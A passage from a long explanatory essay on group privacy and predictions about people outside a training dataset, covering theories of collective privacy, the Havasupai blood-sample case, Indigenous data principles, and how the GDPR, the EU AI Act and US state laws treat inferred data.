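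Nathaniel Raymond, another contributor to Taylor and colleagues, describes an imaginary case. A United Nations agency publishes a map of the fastest-growing refugee camps, leaving out a shelter for former child soldiers. A charity writes on its blog that it helps such children at the camp with the largest influx. An armed group combines the map and the post, finds the camp and abducts the children. Neither publication named a child, so a rule about personal data would not have covered them.

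Taylor says her cases concern potential harm, and she also describes a benign use of the same methods. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, researchers used phone records to find where people had fled, so that health workers could prevent cholera there. Her cases strongly support the view that removing names is not enough protection, but the victims would be individual passengers, residents and children, who would have a complaint about being abandoned, confined or abducted whether or not their group also had one.

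### An interest that nobody can defend alone

Alessandro Mantelero, an Italian lawyer, puts more weight on shared interests. Some lenders score everyone in a small area by the area's average. Many residents may not mind how a lender uses their own data, and those with poor records may even benefit from being scored this way. Mantelero still thinks residents have a collective interest in their area not being treated as a place full of bad debtors. He calls the right to limit such harms "collective privacy". It covers how people use data, particularly to discriminate, and has little to do with secrecy.

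Mantelero compares the residents to employees. Under an Italian law of 1970, employers need an agreement with workers' representatives, or official permission, before they install equipment that could monitor staff. A union sees the whole workplace and is harder to intimidate than one worker. The people in a data cluster cannot elect representatives, because they don't know each other and a new analysis may group them differently. Mantelero therefore wants data protection authorities to supervise a risk assessment before large analyses begin, with consumer and civil rights associations taking part. Companies would pay fees to cover the cost.

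This is the most practical of the proposals, but it works without a group right. An authority that blocks a harmful analysis is carrying out a public duty, like a food inspector who closes a restaurant. The diners have an interest in the inspection, but they don't hold a right to it as a group.

In a 2017 article, the data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt distinguished three kinds of group. People join collectives for a common purpose, and they belong to ascriptive groups through an inherited or incidental trait such as ethnicity. Ad hoc groups may last only as long as a company finds them useful. Mittelstadt argued that members of an ad hoc group still have a collective interest in what others conclude about the group and how they act on those conclusions. He proposed weighing this interest alongside individual privacy and the benefits of the analysis.

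The fact that ad hoc groups cannot speak for themselves does not rule out a group right to privacy, since babies have rights that their parents exercise for them. But a guardian needs to know whom she represents and roughly what would be good for them, and both can be hard to work out for an ad hoc group.

### Keeping secrets and blocking inferences

Loi and Christen think the debate confuses two things a group might want. One is to keep outsiders from learning what its members share with each other, which they call "what happens in Vegas stays in Vegas" privacy. The other, inferential privacy, is to stop outsiders from drawing conclusions about anyone who has a certain feature.

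Loi and Christen further distinguish two kinds of group secrecy. Members of a secret sect want nobody outside to know what they know. A football team only needs to keep its plan from its opponents until it's too late for them to use it, so a television audience can hear the huddle without harming the team. In both cases the group's privacy differs from the sum of its members' privacy, because the members have shared their secrets with each other. Loi and Christen agree with Floridi that a group can have a right to this kind of privacy. A football club has an interest in hiding a player's personal troubles from its rivals, and it still has that interest after the player moves to another club.

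They reject a right of ad hoc groups to block inferences, drawing on the two main theories of what rights are for. If rights protect interests, an ad hoc group has only the combined interests of its members. If rights give their holder control over what others must do, somebody has to exercise that control, and the shoppers who share Alice's pattern cannot make decisions as a group. They could organise after finding out about the pattern, as Facebook's early users found other fans of an obscure band by clicking on its name. But they would then be a different kind of group, one that can make decisions together.

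Loi and Christen also doubt that anybody has an absolute right against such inferences. With such a right, current smokers in the smoking example could have vetoed the research, which would have harmed people who had not yet started smoking. At most, Loi and Christen would give individuals, rather than groups, a limited right that puts no unreasonable burden on others.

They leave open whether an organised group, such as a tribe or a church, could have a right to block inferences about its members. In practice, most claims of group privacy have been of this kind.

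### Who belongs, and who speaks?

Thirty people can form more than a billion groups, since each person can be in or out. Kieron O'Hara and Dave Robertson, who make this point in Taylor and colleagues, would protect only groups whose members think of themselves as members. This keeps the number manageable but excludes every ad hoc group. Floridi would count only groups that somebody has profiled, but a retailer can profile thousands of groups in a day. If the retailer drops one product from Alice's pattern, some shoppers leave the group and others join, and it is unclear whether a right against the old profile applies to the new one.

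Members' interests can also conflict. In the insurance example, all 875 customers with the pattern paid $457 a year, though only 400 were ill. Suppose the insurer offers to test all of them and charge each the true cost. The 475 healthy customers would pay nothing, and the 400 ill ones would pay $1,000. If the group held the right to refuse and decided by majority vote, the healthy could waive it and more than double the price for the ill. If each customer held the right individually, the ill could refuse the test, although refusing might reveal what they wanted to hide, as with the employees who withheld their results.

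When a group does have leaders, they may use its right to privacy against its own members. Feminist writers have long argued that respect for family privacy helped hide violence within families. A comparable problem reached the US Supreme Court in 1978. The Santa Clara Pueblo, a tribe in New Mexico, admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, whose children it had excluded, sued. The court decided that federal judges could not hear her case against the tribe, partly out of respect for the tribe's right to govern itself. The case concerned membership rather than data, but a tribe that controls data about its members must also decide who they are.

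These conflicts are reasons to limit group rights, much as the law limits the powers of parents. They are stronger reasons to limit a group's power to consent for its members than its power to refuse. A tribe that gives away its members' data exposes people who would have objected. If it refuses, members lose only the chance to take part, though that can be a serious loss for a sick person who wants to join a medical study.

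### Courts want to know who was harmed

The European Convention on Human Rights lets "any person, nongovernmental organisation or group of individuals" complain to the European Court of Human Rights. Van der Sloot's chapter in Taylor and colleagues shows that the provision for groups has meant little for privacy. The convention's drafters had just seen governments persecute whole populations, and they wanted to restrain states in general. But the court came to treat the right to privacy, in Article 8, as protection for each person's own development. It usually rejects complaints about a law that has not affected the complainant, about harm that has yet to happen, or on behalf of the public. It accepts a group only as a set of individuals who have each suffered harm.

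In 1995 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then filtered cases for the European Court of Human Rights, rejected a privacy complaint from the Church of Scientology in Paris. It reasoned that a church can exercise freedom of religion on behalf of its members, but that Article 8, the right to respect for private life, has "more an individual than a collective character". Since 2002 the court has sometimes let companies and other organisations rely on Article 8, but van der Sloot counted only about ten such cases, compared with thousands from individuals.

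The court has protected groups indirectly, through their members. In 2001 it accepted that living in a caravan was part of a British woman's identity as a Gypsy. In 2012, ruling on a complaint by a Turkish man of Roma origin, it held that severe negative stereotyping of a group can affect its members' self-worth, and so their private life. Both applicants lost, but the second ruling matters for predictions because it lets people complain about generalisations that don't mention them. It is harder to apply to Alice, because nobody's self-worth depends on buying certain products.

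The European Court of Human Rights has relaxed its demand for proof of individual harm when that demand would make complaints impossible. In 1978 it let German lawyers challenge a law on secret surveillance although they could not show that anyone had spied on them. In 2024 it went further in a case about climate change. It rejected the complaints of four older Swiss women because heatwaves had not affected them severely enough as individuals, but it accepted a complaint from an association of more than 2,000 such women and ruled in its favour under Article 8. The judges stressed that climate change was a special case, but their reasoning would also suit predictions well, since predictions can spread harm so widely that no one victim stands out. An association of shoppers could bring such a case only if somebody first discovered that they were being profiled and founded the association.

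### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are a tribe of about 650 people who live in the Grand Canyon and have a high rate of diabetes. In 1990, researchers from Arizona State University began taking blood from members who hoped to learn why. About 200 people gave samples under a broadly worded consent form for the study of "behavioral/medical disorders". The researchers found no genetic explanation for the diabetes. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia to America. The tribe found out in 2003, when one of its members, Carletta Tilousi, heard a doctoral student at the university present his research.

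The tribe banned the university's researchers from its land and sued, along with some of its members. A judge dismissed the case on a procedural point, but an appeal court revived it in 2008. The university settled in April 2010, paying $700,000 to 41 members, returning the remaining samples and promising other help, including scholarships. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the tribe had any right over genetic information about its people.

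The case involved several wrongs to different people. Those who gave blood for diabetes research could complain that scientists had used it for other research. Research linking the Havasupai with schizophrenia or inbreeding could stigmatise every member, including those who never gave a sample and so were in Alice's position. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origin in the canyon, which its leaders regarded as the basis of its sovereignty. Any harm to that sovereignty would fall on the tribe itself, since no member governs the reservation alone. This is a better example than a private funeral of a harm that doesn't reduce to harms to members.

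Loi and Christen left open the case of an organised people objecting to inferences about itself, and the tribe is also such a group. Its claim is strongest over the blood samples themselves. Withholding them would not have kept the migration finding secret for long, because geneticists could reach the same conclusion by studying other Native Americans. If the neighbouring Hualapai, who are close relatives of the Havasupai, consented to research, the results could expose the Havasupai much as one volunteer's data can expose another person. To prevent that, a group right to privacy would have to let one tribe veto research on another.

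The Havasupai could act because they had a list of members, an elected council and land from which they could exclude researchers. The Navajo Nation used similar powers in 2002 to put a moratorium on genetic research within its territory. This is a group right that works in practice but, like all such rights, it also restricts members who disagree, in this case Navajo who would like to take part.

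### Indigenous authority over data

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and their allies, issued the CARE principles in 2019 to extend that kind of authority to data that outsiders already hold. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance was responding to a campaign for scientists to make their data easy to find and reuse, which can disadvantage a people whose data others have collected without asking.

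The principles cover much more than personal records. Indigenous data can include facts about a people's land, language and resources as well as about its members, so the people keeps its authority over the data even when names are removed. If a government agency published average rates of illness for a reservation, the tribe could claim a say under the principles even though no individual could be identified. This is close to what Vedder wanted for categories of people, except that a tribe, unlike a category, can exercise the right.

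The principles bind only those who adopt them, and they depend on a people having institutions that its members accept. Most Native Americans live outside reservations. A hospital in Phoenix might hold the records of patients from dozens of tribes, and some of those patients may not officially belong to any tribe. The principles don't determine which council should speak for these patients, or whether any should. They fit retailers' clusters even less well, because the claim to authority comes from a people's history of governing itself, which such clusters don't have.

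### What American ethics boards may not count

The boards that review research before it begins might protect groups that cannot speak for themselves. Under the Common Rule, the regulation that governs most federally funded research on people in the United States, these boards must weigh a study's risks against its benefits but should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

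There is a sensible reason for this rule. A board that had to predict how politicians would use a finding could block almost any study of poverty, crime or race, and its members would end up judging policies instead of research. But the rule also excludes much of the harm that worries writers on group privacy. A board reviewing the volunteers' study would carefully examine the risk of a leak. It would have good grounds to ignore the risk that an insurer would later use the results to charge Alice more, because that would be a consequence of applying the knowledge.

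Some research doesn't go through the boards. The rule protects identifiable living individuals, so it generally doesn't require consent or review when a scientist receives old blood samples without names. After the Havasupai case, officials proposed requiring consent for such samples, but they dropped the idea from the final revision in 2017. The revised rule leaves tribal law in force, so a tribe with its own research code can demand more. Companies that analyse their customers with private money don't need to follow the rule.

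In 1999 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised President Clinton, recommended that when research on stored biological samples might harm a group, scientists should plan the study to reduce that harm and consult the group's representatives when appropriate. The Havasupai council could have told the researchers which topics its people would object to. But a team studying shopping habits would have no representatives to consult, and it would not know which shoppers made up the group until it had finished the analysis.

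## Does European data protection law cover these predictions?

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to shops as well as to scientists, whereas American ethics boards do not oversee a retailer that analyses its customers with its own money. Under the GDPR, an organisation that uses personal data needs one of six legal grounds, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that her own interests do not outweigh, and it must normally tell her what it is doing. These rules apply only if the data are personal, which the regulation defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

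If Alice, the volunteers, the research team and the retailer are all in the European Union, the law treats three steps differently: the team makes the table from the volunteers' records, the retailer acquires it, and the retailer looks up Alice's basket in it.

### Making the table

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, meaning information about people whom nobody could identify by any means reasonably likely to be used. If the team anonymises the records, it can analyse them or train a model on them without following the regulation. Anonymising them is itself a use of personal data, so the team needs a legal ground for that step. Alice has no rights here because none of the records relates to her. This would be true even if every volunteer's name were still attached.

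Research teams often replace names with codes instead, and keep a list that links the two. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, ruled on such data in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed some of the comments, with codes in place of names, to the auditing firm Deloitte without telling the writers. According to the court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), coded data need not be personal for everyone, because the codes may prevent a recipient from identifying anybody. But the agency had collected the comments and could identify the writers, so it had to tell them about the transfer in advance, whether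 or not the data were personal for Deloitte.

On this reasoning, the team must tell the volunteers if it plans to pass their coded records to a company. The regulation may then not apply when the company trains a model on the records. Mondaq's *It's nothing personal* also discusses this possibility.

One passage of the GDPR is relevant to people in Alice's position. The regulation makes it easier to reuse personal data for statistics, but according to recital 162 a statistical purpose implies that nobody will use the results for "measures or decisions regarding any particular natural person". A team that relied on these looser rules and then sold its table for scoring shoppers would be hard to defend. But recitals only guide how courts read the binding articles, and any breach would concern the volunteers' data, so Alice would find it difficult to complain.

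### Holding the model

In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data can be anonymous. The board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that regulators must decide case by case, because a model's parameters can retain facts from its training records that someone may later be able to extract. For example, a model tuned on one man's recordings to imitate his voice is not anonymous.

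The board's test depends on how likely anyone is to get contributors' personal data out of a model. The volunteers' table would easily pass, because its four numbers reveal practically nothing about any one of 10,000 people. A large language model that can reproduce passages of its training text might fail.

Predictions about people outside the training data don't count in the test for whether a model is anonymous, although the European Data Protection Board noted that developers often design models to make such predictions. A model that accurately predicted those people's illnesses could still be anonymous if it revealed nothing about the people whose data it was trained on.

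If the team collected the volunteers' records illegally but made the model anonymous before giving it to the retailer, the board thinks the illegality should not affect the retailer's later use of the model. If the model still contained personal data, the board would expect the retailer to have checked that the team made it lawfully. In both cases, the GDPR applies to any personal data the retailer then collects and feeds into the model.

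### When does a prediction "relate to" Alice?

When the retailer looks up the purchases on Alice's loyalty card, it is clearly using her personal data. Under the GDPR, this is profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, behaviour or finances. It is less obvious that the resulting 46% estimate is also her personal data, since she never supplied it and it comes from the volunteers' records.

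In 2007 the Article 29 Working Party proposed a test for deciding whether information relates to someone. Any one of three links is enough:

- **Content.** The information is about her, as a medical file is about the patient.
- **Purpose.** Somebody uses it, or is likely to use it, to evaluate her, influence her or treat her in a certain way.
- **Result.** Using it is likely to affect her rights or interests, even if it is mainly about something else. A taxi firm that tracks its cars to serve customers faster also holds data relating to its drivers, because the tracking can show how well they work.

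The 46% figure is linked to Alice in all three ways. The table is different because nothing in it identifies her, even if the retailer bought it to score its customers.

The CJEU at first read "relating to" more narrowly. In *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), three applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal memos officials wrote about their cases. Each memo contained facts about the applicant, such as ethnicity and religion, and usually a legal analysis of whether she qualified. The court held that the facts were personal data but that the analysis in itself was not. Bloomberg Law's *The European Court of Justice's Key Decision Endorsing a Narrow Definition* quotes the court's reasoning that the analysis was at most information about how the authority had applied the law to the applicant's situation. A retailer could try to argue in the same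 way that the 46% only records how a general table applies to Alice's basket.

The CJEU interpreted personal data more broadly in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, asked for his marked exam script, but the accountants' institute refused because it did not consider the script personal data. The court held that personal data include opinions and assessments linked to a particular person by their "content, purpose or effect", and that both Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments qualified. It contrasted an exam, which measures one candidate, with a representative survey, which seeks information that does not depend on any one respondent. The volunteers' study resembles the survey, while scoring Alice is more like marking an exam.

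*Nowak* did not overrule *YS*, but a 2023 case about the credit agency CRIF makes it hard for the retailer to argue that its prediction about Alice isn't personal data. The CJEU said in that case that personal data include information that results from processing someone's data, such as an assessment of their creditworthiness. So Alice can ask the retailer for the 46% it predicted for her.

Alice would find it harder to have the prediction corrected. Nowak could not use the law to correct his wrong answers, since they showed what he knew at the time, but he could have complained if someone had mixed up his script with another candidate's. Likewise, Alice could object if the retailer had used her neighbour's receipts. But if the receipts were hers and she is healthy, the retailer can reply that 46% was a fair estimate. In their 2018 guidelines on profiling, European regulators discuss a clinic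 whose software places a man in the group most likely to get heart disease. They say that this profile is not necessarily inaccurate even if he never becomes ill, though he may add a statement to the file. The right to accurate data therefore gives little help to the 475 healthy people with Alice's pattern.

### Health data that Alice never disclosed

The GDPR is stricter about special category data, which include data revealing a person's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. An organisation may use them only if one of a short list of exceptions applies, and for a shop the only realistic exception is usually explicit consent.

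Under EU law, special category data can include facts that are not sensitive in themselves. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including their partners' names, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), which concerned a man who had not filed a declaration, the CJEU held that publishing a partner's name is a use of special category data, because a reader can deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. According to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the rule covers any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information". It also protects the partner, even though someone else supplied the name.

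A couple's names often reveal their sexual orientation, whereas Alice's basket leaves her more likely to be healthy than ill. Two later rulings suggest that this difference may not matter much. In 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court said that the restriction applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. In 2024, in a case about a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon, it held that orders for medicines available only from pharmacies are health data, even though a customer may be buying for someone else, so it is enough that the medicine is probably for the customer.

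The court did not say how probable. Alice's basket also contains ordinary products, which reveal less about her health than a medicine does until somebody compares them with the table. The 2018 guidelines cover that situation. The regulators wrote that profiling can create special category data from ordinary data, for example by inferring someone's health from their food shopping combined with facts about the food. They also cited Kosinski and colleagues' study of Facebook Likes.

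If the regulators are right, the retailer needs Alice's explicit consent before it calculates the 46%. It also needs consent from a shopper without the pattern, since a 1% chance of illness is information about health too. This protection is strong and does not depend on whether either woman was in the study.

The definition of health data is hard to limit. Alice's postcode alone raises the estimate from 5% to 10%, so on the widest reading every address would be health data. Courts could avoid this by considering whether someone uses the address to draw a conclusion about health, which would cover the retailer but not the postman. But the Meta ruling makes the company's aim irrelevant, so the court would first have to qualify that ruling.

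If the 46% estimate is not special category data, the retailer can claim a legitimate interest in using it. According to the EDPB, the interest must be lawful, specific and real, there must be no less intrusive way to pursue it, and Alice's interests must not override it. Regulators would consider, among other things, whether she could reasonably expect this use of her data. Few shoppers expect a supermarket to estimate their chance of having a disease. If the retailer uses the estimate for direct marketing, Alice can stop that use simply by objecting.

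### Scores that decide what people get

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In most cases the person must also be able to have a human reconsider it.

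Companies can try to avoid the article by having one company calculate a score and another act on it. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates scores that banks use in this way. It assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that she will behave as the group has behaved, which is how the retailer arrives at Alice's 46%. After a bank refused someone a loan because of a SCHUFA score, the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

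In December 2023 the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, because the credit agency, SCHUFA, would not have made a decision and the bank did not know how the score worked. The ruling matters for people who were never in the dataset because it covers companies that make predictions about people they never deal with.

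The retailer's leaflet would probably fall outside Article 22, since regulators think most targeted advertising has no significant effect. They think a price difference can have a significant effect if it effectively prevents someone from buying. If an insurer automatically charged Alice $457 instead of $50, the difference might well meet that condition.

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what such a company must explain, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of the firm's automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough, but showing how different facts about her would have changed the result may be. A company that relies on trade secrecy must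 give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

Under this ruling, the retailer might have to tell Alice that the estimate would have been 1% instead of 46% without a certain product in her basket. But the right concerns how a company used her data, and it does not clearly entitle her to learn who the volunteers were, how the team recruited them, or whether they resemble her. She would need to know these things to judge whether 46% is a good estimate.

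### Inferences that the AI Act bans

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act restricts some predictions directly, without asking whose personal data anyone used. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that:

- use biometric data, such as a face or voice, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation
- infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
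- predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits

Each ban protects people whether or not they were in the training data, and applies however accurate the system is. The bans also cover selling such a system, so they can apply before anyone has made a prediction about Alice. They come closer than anything in the GDPR to what Mühlhoff wants.

However, these bans are narrow. The first would cover the model that Tschantz and colleagues describe, which predicts sexual orientation from photographs of faces. It would not cover a model that predicts the same trait from Facebook Likes, because Likes are not biometric data. The European Commission also reads the ban on emotion recognition as limited to biometric data, so an employer could still use software to look for signs of distress in the text of emails. The police may still use software to support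 a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

The Act also bans "social scoring" based on people's social behaviour or on their known, inferred or predicted characteristics, if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to harmful treatment in an unrelated context. The ban might cover an insurer that priced Alice's policy by her groceries, but it is unclear how far it applies to ordinary commercial pricing.

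### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to these laws. The part on AI has passed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that members gave it final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. This part postpones some of the AI Act's obligations, including those for "high-risk" systems such as credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance.

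They also ban "nudifying" tools, which make fake intimate images of real people. According to the law firm Legance (2026), that ban would apply from 2 December 2026. It is an interesting precedent for predictive privacy because these tools generate an image of a person's body from data that does not show it, and nobody would defend such an image by saying it was accurate.

The part on the GDPR is still under negotiation. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* describes the Commission's proposal, under which information would not have been personal data for an organisation that had no reasonable means of identifying the person. This could have helped an advertising company that knows Alice only as a number stored in her browser, but not the retailer, which has her name on a loyalty card. The advertising company might have argued that a label like "probably ill" attached to that number was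 not personal data, even though the label would still determine which offers Alice saw.

The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, announced its own position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would keep the existing definition of personal data, as the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor had urged. The Council would instead add rules on pseudonymised data. A Council working paper proposed asking the EDPB for an opinion on when codes prevent outsiders from identifying people. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an earlier Council draft also dropped the Commission's changes to Article 22.

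On AI training, the Council is closer to the Commission. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council would let companies train models on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest, subject to a right to object. Only people whose data go into the model would have that right. Easier training would produce more models that can make predictions about everyone else, who could not object at the training stage because none of their data would be used.

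Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The Parliament has yet to agree its own, which Rudl expects in February 2027. *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament had tabled. Once the Parliament has a position, it must negotiate a common text with the Council and the Commission, so the GDPR's rules on predictions remain unchanged in December 2026.

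### Are non-members unprotected?

In *Predictive Analytics and the GDPR*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) criticise data protection law for being too individualistic. Mühlhoff argues that the law protects the people whose data go into a model but not the people the model makes predictions about. Under the law described above, this is true of two of the three steps.

| Step | What contributors have | What Alice has |
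|---|---|---|
| Making the table | Full rights, unless the records are anonymous | No rights |
| Holding the model | Rights if someone could extract their data from it | No rights under the GDPR, but the AI Act bans a few kinds of system |
| Looking up Alice's basket | No rights, unless the model contains their data | Rights to be told, to see the estimate and to object, and probably a requirement for her explicit consent |

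The claim is wrong at the last step. The GDPR protects Alice because the retailer uses her data, even though other people's data produced the table. She may even be better protected than the volunteers, since the GDPR does not protect their anonymised records.

Mühlhoff's claim is stronger if it is about what happens in practice. Alice can exercise these rights only if she finds out about the estimate, and a retailer that ignores its duty to tell her is unlikely to answer her questions honestly. Regulators can investigate without a complaint, but they have to know where to look. Every right in the last row of the table also arises separately for each shopper, so the law has no point at which anyone considers the model's effect on all 875 people with the pattern.

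Some predictions never become anyone's personal data. A lender that closes its branch in Alice's postcode because of an area average may not have used information about any identifiable resident. An official who estimates where the migrants on a boat come from may not know anyone's name. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activity. If a former partner pastes Alice's posts into a language model at home and asks whether she is ill, the regulation may not apply to him, although the company that runs the model still has its own duties.

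## How does American privacy law treat inferences?

In Europe, one regulation protects Alice whatever kind of company uses her data. But American privacy law developed industry by industry, with separate federal laws for hospitals and health insurers, banks, and websites that collect data from children under 13. These laws largely follow principles that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, set out in 1998: a company should tell people what it collects, give them a choice about how it uses the data, let them see the data, and keep it secure.

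American privacy rules mostly apply when a company collects a fact from a person or receives it from another company. A shop that works out Alice's illness from her groceries has collected only a record of what she bought. The federal health privacy law covers health care providers and insurers, so it doesn't apply to the shop.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 is a partial exception. It regulates firms that supply reports on people for decisions about credit, jobs, insurance or housing, and those reports can include scores. If an insurer bought Alice's 46% from such a firm and charged her more because of it, the insurer would have to tell her, and she could dispute errors in the report. The act does not cover a shop that scores its own customers for advertising.

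### What rules about collection miss

In *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022), the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman gives two reasons why controlling one's own data no longer protects privacy. People can't tell what a model could infer from harmless-looking facts, so they don't know which ones to guard. Companies can also make predictions about people who were never in the dataset, which she calls "information that might be about you". Privacy law is built around personal, identifiable information, so it doesn't cover the pooled data behind these predictions.

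Solow-Niederman argues that the law should regulate companies that process other people's data to draw inferences, as well as the dealings between individuals and the companies they use. In a review of her draft for Jotwell, the legal scholar Paul Ohm gives the example of Clearview AI, which copied millions of photos from Facebook, LinkedIn and Venmo to train a face-recognition service for the police. Unlike Target, which had dealings with the women it scored, Clearview had none with the people it identified, so a rule requiring companies to get their users' consent would not have helped those people.

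Her proposals include closer scrutiny of mergers that would give a company much more computing power, and FTC action against websites that forbid such copying but fail to stop it. Both would take effect before anyone makes a prediction, as Mühlhoff wants. They would work better against Clearview than against the retailer, which needs only four numbers and almost no computing power. Ohm notes that the article defers the hard question of how to stop harmful inferences without stopping scientific ones.

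### California

*Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026), a post for a University of Minnesota law journal, argues that the law is unclear on inferred data and that people can do little to see or challenge such data. That describes federal law fairly well, but a few states have partly addressed the issue.

California's 2018 Consumer Privacy Act counts "inferences drawn" from other data to build a profile of someone as personal information. Blanke calls this one of the act's most significant features. The act defines inferences to include assumptions as well as conclusions and sets no minimum probability, so a 46% estimate can qualify. It defines a "consumer" as any California resident, so Alice has rights over the estimate whether or not she was in the study.

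In *Opinion No. 20-303*, California's attorney general and his deputy, Bonta and Lee (2022), concluded that a consumer's right to see the information a business has collected about her includes inferences the business made itself. They were answering a question from Kevin Kiley, a state legislator. They reason that the right covers everything collected "about" a consumer, including information that did not come from her, so a business cannot withhold an inference on the ground that it made the inference rather than collected it.

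Under their reading, a business must disclose an inference if it meets two conditions:

- The business drew it from any of the kinds of information the act lists, such as purchases, location or online activity. An inference from public records also counts, even though the business needn't disclose the records themselves.
- The business used it to build a profile, meaning to predict something about the consumer. A shop that looks up a full postcode to deliver a parcel and then deletes it has not done this.

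The retailer's 46% estimate meets both conditions. Bonta and Lee add that the act does not require a business to reveal trade secrets, but they distinguish a secret algorithm from its result for one person. The retailer could keep the table secret but would have to show Alice her estimate, unless it proved that the estimate was itself a trade secret.

Alice would find it harder to get rid of the estimate. Holder (2020), in *What We Don't Know They Know*, points out that some of the act's rights cover only information collected from the consumer. One is the right to delete, so Alice can ask the retailer to erase facts she supplied but may not be able to make it erase the 46%. Since 2023 she has also been able to tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information, including information it has analysed concerning her health, to what it needs for the goods or services she asked for.

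The act does not cover "aggregate consumer information", which describes a group and can't be linked to any particular person, so the volunteers' table is exempt. Larger models are a harder case because the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024) added that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". This clearly covers a language model that repeats someone's address from its training data. But the wording doesn't distinguish that model from one that infers a stranger's city from her posts, and that inference is also personal information. On a literal reading, a model could therefore contain the personal information of people who were never in its training data. The European Data Protection Board's test for anonymous models leaves those people out.

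California's definition of "deidentified" data has a similar ambiguity. It requires that the data cannot reasonably be used to "infer information about" a particular consumer. If that means any consumer, the requirement is close to a ban on disclosure as Dalenius defined it, and hardly any useful dataset could meet it. The more natural reading is that the data must reveal nothing about the people whose records they came from.

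### Washington and the newer laws

The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) is the American law that fits Alice's case best. It defines "collect" to include inferring and deriving. Its definition of health data covers information a company processes to associate someone with a health condition, even if the company extrapolated it from non-health data by machine learning. A company may collect such data only with the person's consent or as needed to provide a product she requested. The retailer would therefore need Alice's consent before looking up her basket, and the volunteers could not give it for her. The retailer would also need separate consent to share the estimate and a signed authorisation to sell it.

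The act avoids a problem with the European definition of health data, under which every address might qualify. In Washington, Alice's grocery purchases count as health data only when someone processes them to link her to a condition. It is arguable whether 46% is enough to "identify" her health status, as the main definition requires. The act applies to companies of any size, and Alice can demand that they delete her data even from backups. It exempts government agencies and research overseen by an ethics board, and it doesn't protect people in their role as employees.

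Other states have added narrower protections. The table shows what Alice could do about the retailer's estimate in each.

| State | Alice's position |
|---|---|
| California | She can see the estimate, stop its sale and limit its use |
| Washington | The retailer needs her consent first, and she can have the estimate deleted |
| Colorado, rules in force since 2023 | The retailer generally needs her consent to infer her health, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, unless the purpose is obvious and it deletes the result within 24 hours |
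| Minnesota, since July 2025 | If the estimate leads to a serious decision, such as a refusal of insurance, she can ask why and what would have changed the result |
| Maryland, since October 2025 | The retailer may not sell her sensitive data, even with her consent |
| Connecticut, since July 2026 | She can see inferences about her and learn whether anyone uses them for serious decisions |

As in Europe, all of these laws cover Alice although her data trained nothing, but none gives her a say over the table.

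### Is sorting people unfair in itself?

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the FTC can enforce against companies in every state. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. In December 2024, the commission announced settlements with two data brokers, companies that buy and resell information about people they never deal with.

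According to the commission's notice in the Federal Register (2024), Gravy Analytics claimed to process more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion mobile devices. It used the signals to sort people into groups for advertisers, including people who had attended a cancer charity run or church. The Federal Register (2024) notice on the other broker, Mobilewalla, describes groups of pregnant women, Hispanic churchgoers and people who took part in union organising.

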